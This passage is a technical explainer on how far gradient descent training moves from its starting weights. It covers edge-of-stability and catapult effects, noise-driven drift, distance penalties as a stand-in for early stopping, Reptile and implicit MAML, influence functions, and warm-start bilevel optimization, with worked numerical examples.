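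In classification, the effect of a large starting scale also fades as training continues. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) points out that infinitely long training leads to the solution that a small start favours, however large the starting scale. The length of training therefore helps determine which bias applies. In regression, a run that begins in the lazy regime stays there.

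### Homogeneous networks

Part of the result extends to homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of their parameters. Boursier and colleagues describe the extension, which they attribute to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters θ tends towards a KKT point of the problem

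minimize ‖θ‖² subject to y f(θ, x) ≥ 1 for every training example

where f(θ, x) is the network's output. A KKT point satisfies the basic conditions for a minimum of this problem, in the same way that a point with zero gradient satisfies the basic condition for a minimum of an ordinary function.

The problem is to find the parameters nearest to zero that classify every example with a confidence of at least 1. For a linear classifier, it has a single KKT point, so the starting point can't affect the limit. For a nonlinear network, it can have many, some of which may not be optimal. The starting point can then determine which one training approaches, even after infinitely many steps. Boursier and colleagues note that researchers had to analyse the training path in detail to establish which KKT point training reaches in one class of symmetric datasets.

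## Large steps and noisy gradients, which move training away from nearby minima

Gradient descent can miss the nearest solution of a diagonal network even when its steps are infinitely small. Real training takes larger steps and usually computes each one from a random sample of the data. Both can take a run much farther from its start.

A neural network's loss, unlike that of linear regression, curves more sharply in some places than in others, so the same step size can be too large to converge to one solution but small enough to converge to another.

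### Why training can't settle at a sharp minimum

The sharpness of a point is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, or formally the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Close to a minimum, the loss along the sharpest direction rises by roughly ½ax², where x is the displacement from the minimum and a is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. If a is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum with a sharpness above 2/η, unless it happens to land there with no displacement in the sharp directions.

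Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², the solutions form the curve uv = 1, and the sharpness at each solution is u² + v². Training starts at (5, 0.1). The nearest solution is about (5.004, 0.200), which is 0.1 away, but its sharpness is about 25, above the limit of 20 for a step size of 0.1.

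Each step subtracts η(uv − 1)v from u and η(uv − 1)u from v. The table shows where training goes.

| Step | u | v | Output uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.005 | 0.350 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.979 | −0.026 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 4.976 | 0.537 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 4.517 | −0.701 | −3.16 |
| 7 | 4.225 | 1.180 | 4.99 |
| 8 | 3.754 | −0.504 | −1.89 |
| 10 | 3.545 | 0.185 | 0.66 |
| End | 3.549 | 0.282 | 1.00 |

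The first step jumps over the nearest solution. The error then changes sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time, until the loss is almost 70 times its starting value. Meanwhile u falls, which lowers the curvature, and the oscillations die out. Training ends at a distance of 1.46 from its start, nearly 15 times as far away as the nearest solution, where the sharpness is 12.7.

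The fall happens because u² − v² shrinks. With infinitely small steps, u² − v² would stay constant, as 2a − b did in linear regression, and training would end almost exactly at the nearest solution. A finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². This factor is close to 1 when the error uv − 1 is small, but at the largest error in this run, a single step cuts u² − v² by 17%. Over the whole run, u² − v² halves from 25 to 12.5.

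A forecaster who knew the limit could look for the nearest solution with sharpness below 20. That solution is about (4.47, 0.22), at a distance of 0.55, but training does not end there either. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that training on factorization problems of this kind often ends well below the limit. With a step size of 0.05 the limit is 40, and training ends at about (5.00, 0.20).

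Every solution of this model computes the same function. Doubling the step size from 0.05 to 0.1 made the distance from the start about 15 times as large without changing what the trained model does, so the distance can't be used to estimate the effect of training here.

### Early jumps in wide networks

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a wider version of this model, in which u and v are lists of n numbers, the output f is their dot product divided by √n, and the correct answer is 0. If λ is the curvature, (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, each step changes the output and the curvature as follows:

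fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

Let λ₀ be the curvature at the start. When η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks towards the correct answer and the curvature of a wide network hardly changes, so training is lazy. When η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows at first. Under the second equation, the curvature falls only slightly until f² is comparable to n. It then drops below 2/η, and training converges to a flatter solution. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the early growth the catapult effect. The run from (5, 0.1) is an example, since ηλ₀ is 2.5. When η is above 4/λ₀, training diverges.

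The jump takes a number of steps proportional to log n, so it is brief even in very wide networks. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) adds that the transition at 2/λ₀ becomes more abrupt as the width grows. The theory of wide networks, which predicts that training ends close to the nearest solution, therefore applies only when the steps are small and the network is very wide.

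Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The curvature stayed roughly constant for step sizes below 2/λ₀. For larger step sizes, it fell below 2/η, while the loss rose for fewer than 10 steps. ReLU networks could be trained with step sizes up to about 12/λ₀, three times the theoretical maximum. For a fixed number of steps, the most accurate networks were always those that had jumped. When runs with smaller step sizes continued for proportionally more steps, this advantage remained for the ResNet but disappeared for another image classifier.

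After the jump, training can become lazy again. In a test with 512 MNIST digits, a linear approximation of the network made at step 10 matched the real network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ₀. The solution nearest to the weights at step 10 may therefore predict the final weights better than the solution nearest to the original weights. However, the test compared only accuracy, not weights.

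### Sharpness rises to the limit during training

A run whose sharpness starts well below the limit can still reach it later. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above it. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. This happened in a range of image classifiers and in a transformer trained on text. With momentum, the limit is different, and the sharpness levelled off there instead.

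In one run, the sharpness levelled off at 200 with a step size of 0.01. When the step size was then cut to 0.0067, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at about 300, the new limit. This is good evidence that the step size was holding the sharpness down.

The effect is large in standard image classifiers. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent could follow that path only with a step size below 0.0009, which would require at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps, but the sharpness limit was 12.5, so the run had to leave the small-step path early.

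The step size therefore helps determine which solution training reaches. With squared error, two runs that end at the stability limit but use different step sizes have different final sharpness, so they can't have reached the same solution. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops late in training as the network grows more confident. The experiments don't locate the nearest solution, so they can't show how far from it training ended, but they do show that a forecast should account for the step size.

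The exact limit applies only to full-batch training. With stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. In the lecture slides *Where Training Goes and Its Stability*, Beneventano describes a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which is the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The sharpness of the full loss usually ends up below 2/η, and it is lower with smaller batches.

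### Predicting the averaged path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how training keeps making progress at the limit. Suppose the weights oscillate about a point w along the sharpest direction, with displacement x. The gradient then has three main parts: the gradient at w, a term proportional to x, and ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The second term changes sign with x and averages out. The third has the same sign on both sides, so the oscillations steadily push the weights towards lower sharpness. The averaged path, or central flow, follows the equation

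dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². Below the limit, σ² is zero and the path is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, σ² takes the value that stops the sharpness from rising any further. Training therefore behaves like gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

They tested this on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, which reached the limit after about 2,900 steps. The distance between the real weights and the central flow stayed small, while the distance to the gradient flow path grew large. This test is strong evidence because it compares the weights themselves, although the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training.

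In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derives the central flow for a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. If the slope is ε times as strong as the walls, the weights oscillate from one step to the next, the sharpness fluctuates over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights move along the floor over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The movement along the floor does not require random noise. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

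Other models follow the fluctuations more closely. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the spikes in the loss as well as the rise and fall of the sharpness. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend the central flow and a related model to momentum and Adam.

These theories give a forecaster a better alternative to the nearest solution, but they take more work to use. The sharp directions depend on the weights' current position, so the forecaster has to follow the whole path. The central flow also starts inside the region where the sharpness is below the limit, so it doesn't describe a run that starts outside that region, such as the one from (5, 0.1).

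### How noise moves the weights along the solution set

Noisy gradients can have a similar effect even when the steps are small. Suppose the correct answer in the two-parameter example is randomly 1.1 or 0.9 at each step, and the step size is 0.01. Starting from (5, 0.1), the output gets close to 1 within about 20 steps. The error then stays at about 0.1 in size, with a random sign. The changes to the output cancel over time, but every step shrinks u² − v² by about one part in a million, whatever the sign of the error.

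After about 630,000 steps, u² − v² has halved and the weights are near (3.55, 0.28), roughly where the run with large steps ended. If training continues, they drift towards (1, 1), the flattest solution, which has a sharpness of 2 and is a distance of 4.1 from the starting weights.

The drift is slow because it depends on the square of the step size, η. With steps a tenth as large, fitting the data takes about 10 times as many steps, but drifting the same distance takes about 100 times as many. Blanc and colleagues (2020) identified this kind of drift in networks trained with noisy labels. Li, Wang and Arora (2022) analysed it over roughly 1/η² steps, which is how long it takes to move the weights a substantial distance. Cohen and colleagues point out that such analyses apply only in limiting cases, such as very small step sizes, and only once the loss is near zero.

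The drift also requires noise that persists after the model fits the data. With squared error, every example's gradient is zero when the model reproduces every answer exactly, so stochastic gradient descent stops there. Training keeps moving if the labels change randomly, or if the examples are randomly altered and the model can't fit all the altered copies. In linear regression, noisy labels can't cause the drift, because each step is still a combination of data rows.

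Beneventano uses the same product of two parameters to show that some versions of stochastic gradient descent find smaller weights that represent the same function. The lecture also gives examples where the choice of solution matters. On MNIST, the network's first layer picked out the relevant inputs after small-batch training but not after full-batch training. In a small ReLU network, full-batch training stopped at a poor minimum that small-batch training escaped.

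With a fixed step size, persistent noise also keeps the weights from settling at any one point. Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, model the loss on each batch as a quadratic function. In a simple case, the weights circle the minimum at a distance proportional to the square root of the step size, so cutting the step size to a quarter halves that distance. In other cases, the weights quickly settle into this motion in some directions but still drift slowly towards the minimum in others. Random movement can therefore account for part of the distance between the start and end of a noisy run.

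### How direct are real training paths?

Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, compared the directions of a network's weight vectors saved at different points in training. Their main score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out.

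For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the score was 0.764. It rose to 0.901 without momentum, 0.931 without weight decay and 0.979 without either. Singh and colleagues conclude that without momentum and weight decay, training settles on a solution that is nearby in direction. That solution was less accurate, at about 69% instead of 76%.

The score measures directions from zero, not from the starting point, so a winding path can still score high. If a run never moves farther from its starting point than 10% of the starting vector's length, its score is at least 0.98, however much it zigzags. The baseline can also be well above zero. In an earlier version of the study, *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks and LLMs* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024), two random starting points for ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.374, mainly because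 some weights always start at 1.

The angles between successive movements are more informative. For much of ResNet-50's training, the net movement in each pass through the data was more than 90° from the previous pass's, so the weights took an indirect route and partly retraced their path. Their overall direction still settled early. After about 30 of the 90 passes, the angle between the current and starting weight vectors hardly changed, although the path kept getting longer.

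Singh and colleagues also studied the pretraining of the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The score rose with model size across three models, from 0.678 to 0.759 to 0.815. The angle between the starting and current weights was smaller in larger models. The distance from the start didn't consistently rise or fall with performance, and it was largest for the best model. These results make distance a doubtful measure of training's effect across model sizes, but they don't show whether any model reached the nearest solution.

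Much of the late movement may also be unnecessary. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes, but after the first 40 they froze all the parameters except 1,376, about 0.5% of the total. The final accuracy was within two percentage points of full training, and within one point when they froze the rest after 80 passes instead. Without freezing, those weights would have kept moving, which would have lengthened the path with little effect on accuracy.

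### Small steps and short fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning usually takes fewer and smaller steps than pretraining, so these effects should be weaker. For plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.00001, the sharpness limit is 200,000. Noise-driven drift would also be negligible. In the two-parameter example, 1,000 steps at that step size with errors of about 1 would change u² − v² by one part in 10 million.

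Experiments by Cohen and colleagues partly support this argument. For many networks, gradient descent closely followed the path of infinitely small steps until the sharpness reached the limit, and with small enough steps the sharpness never reached it. The sharpness also rose less in wider networks and on easier tasks, and fine-tuning a capable model on a familiar task may resemble training a wide network on an easy task. But the transformer they trained on text didn't follow the small-step path closely even below the limit, so the argument is weaker for language models.

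A small nominal step size gives less protection with Adam, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. If a parameter's gradients are around 0.0001, a step size of 0.00001 moves it about as far as plain gradient descent would with a step size of 0.1. Regis and Chewi trained a simple multilayer network using AdamW with a step size of 0.00001, and sharpness still reached the limit when measured in a way that accounts for Adam's rescaling. The network wasn't a pretrained language model, but the result shows that a step size of 0.00001 doesn't by itself guarantee that training stays below the limit.

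The vision transformer took about 2,900 steps to reach the limit, so a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps might end before reaching it. But that network started from random weights, and a pretrained model may start closer to the limit, depending on its sharpness on the new task.

Large-step effects should therefore be small when the sharpness, adjusted for the optimizer, stays well below its limit throughout the run. Noise-driven drift should be small in runs of plain stochastic gradient descent with far fewer than 1/η² steps, unless the noise is very large. A developer can check for step-size effects by repeating the run with half the step size and twice as many steps. In the two-parameter example, this would move the endpoint from (3.55, 0.28) to (5.00, 0.20). If the endpoints agree, the step size probably isn't affecting the result, but the endpoint may still not be the nearest solution.

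A short run with small steps can also stay close to its start simply because it stops early, a point Lewkowycz and colleagues make about comparing step sizes over a fixed number of steps. If the loss is still falling when a fine-tuning run ends, the weights haven't reached the solution set, and the nearest solution may be farther from the start than the point where training stopped.

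## Replacing a training run with a distance penalty

To forecast a fine-tuning run that stops before it reaches a solution, a developer can look for weights that lower the loss without moving far, by minimizing

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The added penalty is called a proximal term. A large λ keeps the minimum near the starting point θ₀, like the endpoint of a short run, and a small λ lets it move farther, like the endpoint of a long run. Researchers make this substitution to save computation. If the loss is approximately quadratic, they can find the minimum by solving one system of linear equations, however many steps the real run would take.

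### Why a penalty resembles stopping early

On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηc along a direction with curvature c, where η is the step size. After t steps, training has covered this fraction of the way to the minimum:

1 − (1 − ηc)^t

With the penalty, the minimum is where the two slopes balance, so that c times the distance remaining equals λ times the distance covered. The fraction covered is then

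c/(c + λ)

For small c, the first fraction is about ηtc and the second is about c/λ. These match if λ = 1/(ηt), so doubling the length of the run halves the matching penalty. The table compares the two fractions for η = 0.1 and t = 10, which gives λ = 1. The last column shows the λ that matches the run exactly in that direction.

| Curvature c | Covered by gradient descent | Covered with λ = 1 | λ for an exact match |
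|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.005 |

In the linear regression example, the solutions form the line a + 2b = 5, training starts at (3, 0), and the loss has a curvature of 5 along (1, 2). Ten steps of gradient descent end almost exactly at (3.4, 0.8), but the penalized minimum is at about (3.33, 0.67), where the model outputs 4.67 instead of 5.

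The loss has zero curvature along the line, and neither method moves in that direction. The penalized minimum therefore approaches the nearest solution as λ shrinks to zero, just as gradient descent does as t grows.

The approximation is good in directions where the curvature is far below λ, because both methods barely move, and fairly good where it is far above λ, because both nearly reach the minimum. With infinitely small steps, the two fractions differ by at most about 0.20, which happens when c is about 2.5 times λ. But even when the fractions are close, the remaining errors can differ by a large factor. In the last row of the table, gradient descent leaves 0.1% of the error and the penalty leaves 17%.

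No single λ removes the mismatch. Setting λ to 0.005 would match the training run in the steepest direction, but the penalized solution would then cover 95% of the distance in the direction with curvature 0.1, where training covers less than 10%.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare gradient descent with infinitely small steps to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared distance from zero. They prove that when λ = 1/t, where t is now the training time, early stopping has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression. Risk here means the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients. The bound holds at every stopping time and requires no assumptions about the inputs. However, two estimates can have similar risk without being close to each other, so the theorem supports early stopping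 as a statistical method more than it supports using the penalty to predict the result of one run.

### Choosing the penalty for a real run

A plain gradient descent run of 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.00001 has ηt = 0.01, so the matching λ is 100. The parameters would hardly move along directions with a curvature well below 100. If the step size changes during the run, the sum of all the step sizes replaces ηt.

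Training with momentum corresponds to a weaker penalty. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for small step sizes, momentum mainly multiplies the step size by 1/(1 − m), where m is the fraction of the previous step that carries over. At the common value of m = 0.9, the matching λ is a tenth as large.

If an optimizer rescales the gradient by fixed factors, the penalty should use the matching rescaled distance. Adam's factors change during training, so a fixed penalty can only approximate an Adam run.

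A neural network's loss also isn't quadratic. The substitution is most reliable when the curvature hardly changes over the distance training covers, as in the lazy regime with squared error. Otherwise the penalized loss may have several minima, and the lowest may lie in a valley that gradient descent could reach only by crossing a ridge. Minimizing the penalized loss by gradient descent from θ₀ is less likely to end in such a valley, but it can take about as much compute as the run it replaces.

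### Reptile and the point near every solution set

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn new ones from a few examples. One approach is to look for a good starting point for fine-tuning. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced a simple method called Reptile. In each round, Reptile picks a task, trains from the current starting point φ for k steps to reach weights θ, and then moves the starting point a fraction ε of the way towards them:

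φ ← φ + ε(θ − φ)

One of their two explanations for why this works relies on the nearest-minimum claim. Each task has its own solution set, and a good starting point should be close to all of them. To find one, a developer could minimize the average, over tasks, of half the squared distance from φ to the task's solution set. For a single task, the gradient of half the squared distance is φ minus the closest solution. If training always ended at the closest solution, each round of Reptile would be a step of stochastic gradient descent on the average squared distance.

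This objective differs from the average loss. Nichol and colleagues illustrate this with tasks where a network must learn a sine wave from 10 points. The waves have random heights and phases, so their average is zero everywhere, and a network that minimizes the average loss outputs zero. Many parameter settings do that, but they aren't equally good starting points. Reptile also found a network that outputs roughly zero, but after 32 gradient steps on 10 points from a new wave, the network closely matched that wave, including between and beyond the points.

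Nichol and colleagues call the distance argument informal and say readers should take it much less seriously than their other explanation, which doesn't involve solution sets. They expand the Reptile update for small step sizes and find two main terms. One lowers the average loss across tasks. The other increases the agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task, so a step on one batch also helps with the others. The second term grows relative to the first in proportion to the step size and to k − 1. When k = 1, the second term disappears and Reptile becomes ordinary training on all the tasks together.

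The two explanations apply to different training runs. The expansion is accurate only when the step size times k is small, while the distance argument applies only when training takes enough steps to reach a solution. Reptile's success is weak evidence that training finds the nearest solution, because Reptile could work even if training doesn't find it.

A proximal term makes the distance argument exact even for incomplete training. Suppose each round minimizes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − φ‖² over θ instead of taking k steps. If the minimizer θ is unique and varies smoothly with φ, the gradient of the minimum value with respect to φ is λ(φ − θ). Moving φ towards θ is then gradient descent on this minimum penalized loss, averaged over tasks. The average is low at starting points where a small movement is enough to do well on each task.

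### Implicit MAML

An earlier method, MAML, improves the starting point by differentiating through the fine-tuning run. It calculates how a small change in the starting weights would change the loss after k steps. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) identifies two problems with doing this for long runs. The computer has to store the whole path, and the final weights depend less on the starting weights as the number of steps grows.

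The paper's alternative, implicit MAML, defines the fine-tuned weights θ* as the minimum of the task's loss plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Their derivative with respect to the starting weights has a short formula, given in *Energy-Efficient and Federated Meta-Learning via Projected Stochastic Gradient Ascent* (2021):

dθ*/dθ₀ = (I + H/λ)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the task's loss at θ*. The formula depends only on the endpoint, so the computer doesn't need to store the path. Inverting the matrix directly would take too much computation for a large network, so implicit MAML approximates the result with a few steps of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations.

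In a direction with curvature c, the derivative of the penalized solution with respect to the starting point is λ/(c + λ), which is also the fraction of the distance from the start to the minimum that remains. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the derivative after t steps is (1 − ηc)^t. With the numbers in the table above and a curvature of 5, the derivatives are 0.17 and 0.001, so the penalized solution is far more sensitive to the start than the result of training is. In flat directions both derivatives are 1, so the result of training an overparameterized model still depends partly on the start after any number of steps.

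For implicit MAML, this mismatch matters if the developer chooses a starting point with the penalty and then fine-tunes without it. If the developer also uses the penalty when adapting the model to a new task, adaptation consists of solving the penalized problem, and the formula describes it correctly.

### The question influence functions answer

Suppose that we reduce the weight of one of a model's N training examples by subtracting ε times its loss from the average loss. Setting ε to 1/N removes the example. If θ* is the minimum of the original loss, the influence function's estimate of the change in the parameters is

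H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*) × ε

where H is the Hessian of the average loss and ℓ is the loss on the example. The formula is reliable when the loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. In an overparameterized model some directions are flat, so H has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a damping term, replacing H with H + λI, which has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the loss. The estimate then describes a short move from the trained weights, even though the question was about a run that began elsewhere.

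For example, suppose a two-parameter linear model learns from two examples, the input (1, 2) with target 5 and the input (1, 0) with target 3. The only parameters that fit both are (3, 1). If a developer removes the second example and retrains from (0, 0), training ends at (1, 2), and the output for (1, 0) falls from 3 to 1. But if training continues from (3, 1) without the second example, nothing changes, because (3, 1) still fits the first. The influence function also predicts no change, because the removed example has zero error and therefore zero gradient. The same is true of any model that fits its training data exactly with squared error.

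Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify what influence functions do approximate in neural networks. It is the minimum of an objective with three terms:

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the trained weights, which may not have converged, and f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output for training input xᵢ. Dᵢ, the Bregman divergence built from the loss on example i, measures how far the model's output on that example has moved. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing it amounts to training the model on its own current predictions. The first term therefore keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to θˢ. Bae and colleagues call the minimizing θ, as a function of ε, the proximal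 Bregman response function.

They divide the difference between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained weights.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the distance penalty.
- The non-convergence gap arises because continued training also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the removed one.
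- The linearization error comes from treating the model as linear and the loss as quadratic.
- The solver error comes from solving the linear equations only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured these parts by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and training a network for each stage of the comparison. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. The rows use different kinds of output, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

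| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

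The last two parts are small in every row. Influence functions therefore approximate the penalized problem well, but the penalized problem is a poor substitute for retraining. The same pattern appears in predictions of the loss on test examples. For four convolutional networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the penalized solution, −0.19 to 0.45 with full retraining, and −0.28 to 0.51 with continued training. With so few removals, most of the correlations with full retraining and continued training are hard to distinguish from zero.

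The proximity gap isn't a clean test of whether early stopping is equivalent to a penalty, because Bae and colleagues didn't match λ to the length of the run. They set λ to 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for every other model. Raising λ reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. The linearization error also fell when the network was made wider, as the theory of lazy training predicts, and rose sharply when more examples were removed at once.

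Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually ask. That question can still be useful, for example to a developer looking for mislabelled examples, who wants to know which examples the current model's predictions depend on and doesn't need an exact forecast of retraining. Bae and colleagues also argue that the non-convergence gap counts in favour of influence functions, since the effect of longer training is a distraction. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because what a model would have been like without certain data depends on where the run without those data would have started and ended.

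*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same target for large language models, partly because the effect of removing a training example isn't unique when a model has many solutions.

### Restarting and continuing when there are many solutions

Whether a developer retrains a model or continues training it matters more when they train it repeatedly on changing data. This happens in bilevel optimization, where the outer problem is to adjust something about training and the inner problem is to train the model. In dataset distillation, for example, the outer problem is to adjust a handful of artificial training examples until a model trained on them does well on a large original dataset.

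Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, study what happens when the inner problem has many solutions. A "cold start" resets the model to its original weights after each change to the data. The more common "warm start" continues from the current weights and takes less compute.

Suppose the outer problem alternates between the two examples from the influence function calculation, so the model trains on only one at a time. With a cold start from (0, 0), training ends at (1, 2) for the first example and (3, 0) for the second, and neither solution fits both examples. With a warm start, training moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2), then to (3, 2), (2.6, 1.2), (3, 1.2) and (2.92, 1.04), and converges to (3, 1), which fits both.

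Every stage of the warm-start run ends at the solution nearest to where that stage began. But a forecaster who knew only the original weights and the latest example would wrongly predict (1, 2) or (3, 0), because the current weights also contain information about earlier data. Vicol and colleagues note that cycling a warm start through a fixed set of linear problems in this way is equivalent to the Kaczmarz algorithm, a classic method for solving systems of linear equations.

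They found the same effect in image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of original images that each model classified correctly, using 1 or 10 artificial examples. For the last row, they discarded the warm-start model and trained a new one from scratch on the final artificial examples.

| Method | MNIST, 1 / 10 | Fashion-MNIST, 1 / 10 | CIFAR-10, 1 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 / 89.1 | 33.2 / 83.0 | 17.6 / 46.9 |
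| Warm start | 90.8 / 97.5 | 88.2 / 94.2 | 50.3 / 59.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining | 12.9 / 17.1 | 7.0 / 12.6 | 10.2 / 8.9 |

A model trained with a warm start on a single artificial image classified about 91% of the MNIST digits correctly. The image and its label kept changing during training, and the model accumulated what it learned from each version. Training on the final version alone did little better than random guessing, which would score about 10%. Vicol and colleagues found similar results when the outer problem learned how to alter training images instead of creating them. They also cite an older study by Luketina and colleagues, in which retraining from scratch gave better results than the continued run. That study adjusted weight penalties and random noise rather than images, which may explain the difference.

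The outer problem can have many solutions too. Vicol and colleagues prove that outer optimization also ends at the solution nearest to its starting point if both losses are quadratic, the inner run restarts from zero and converges each time, and the outer gradients are exact. In practice, developers often approximate the outer gradient by differentiating through only the last K steps of inner training. On a quadratic loss, this replaces the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ with a sum close to (H + λI)⁻¹, where λ = 1/(ηK). Truncation therefore has nearly the same effect as adding a distance penalty, for the same reason that stopping early does.

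To test the consequences, they adjusted the target values of 13 artificial data points so that a model trained on them would fit one original point. Many sets of targets would work. Every approximation led to a valid set, but which set depended on the approximation. Coarser approximations gave larger targets, while the exact gradient gave the set nearest to zero.

*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) points out that Vicol and colleagues didn't consider inner runs that restart each time but stop after a fixed number of steps. This case is closer to an ordinary short fine-tuning run than the ones they studied.

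### Estimates that follow the run

Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect of a training example by following its influence through every step of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that the method can account for changes in the step size, the optimizer's implicit bias and when the example appeared. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that the method doesn't require training to have converged.

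A distance penalty can't represent the order of the examples. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 and training takes 10 steps with a step size of 0.1. If an example pushes the weights in that direction at the first step, the remaining nine steps shrink the push to 39% of its original size. If the same push comes at the last step, it remains at full size. The later push has about 2.6 times as much effect on the final weights, but a penalty around the starting or final weights would give the same estimated effect in both cases.

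Unrolling also gives less influence to low-curvature directions than the undamped formula does. With the same step size and number of steps, a constant gradient added throughout training moves the weights by 0.96 times its size in a direction with a curvature of 0.1. The undamped influence function predicts 10 times, because it assumes training runs to convergence. Damping with λ = 1 lowers the prediction to 0.91 times, so a well-chosen penalty recovers much of the benefit of unrolling in such directions.

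Differentiating through an entire training run takes a lot of computation. The 2024 paper therefore introduces an approximation called SOURCE, which divides the run into segments and treats the curvature and gradients within each segment as stationary and independent of each other. SOURCE needs much less computation than differentiating through the entire run and, unlike a single penalty, can represent changes between early and late training.

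Unrolling still uses the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight to estimate the effect of removing the example, and the two can differ. In the earlier example with two training points, a fully converged run ends at (3, 1) for any positive weight on the second point. Reducing the weight slightly therefore has no effect, but if the point is removed, a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). Following every training step doesn't help here, because the solution changes abruptly when the weight reaches zero.

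### Predicting outputs instead of weights

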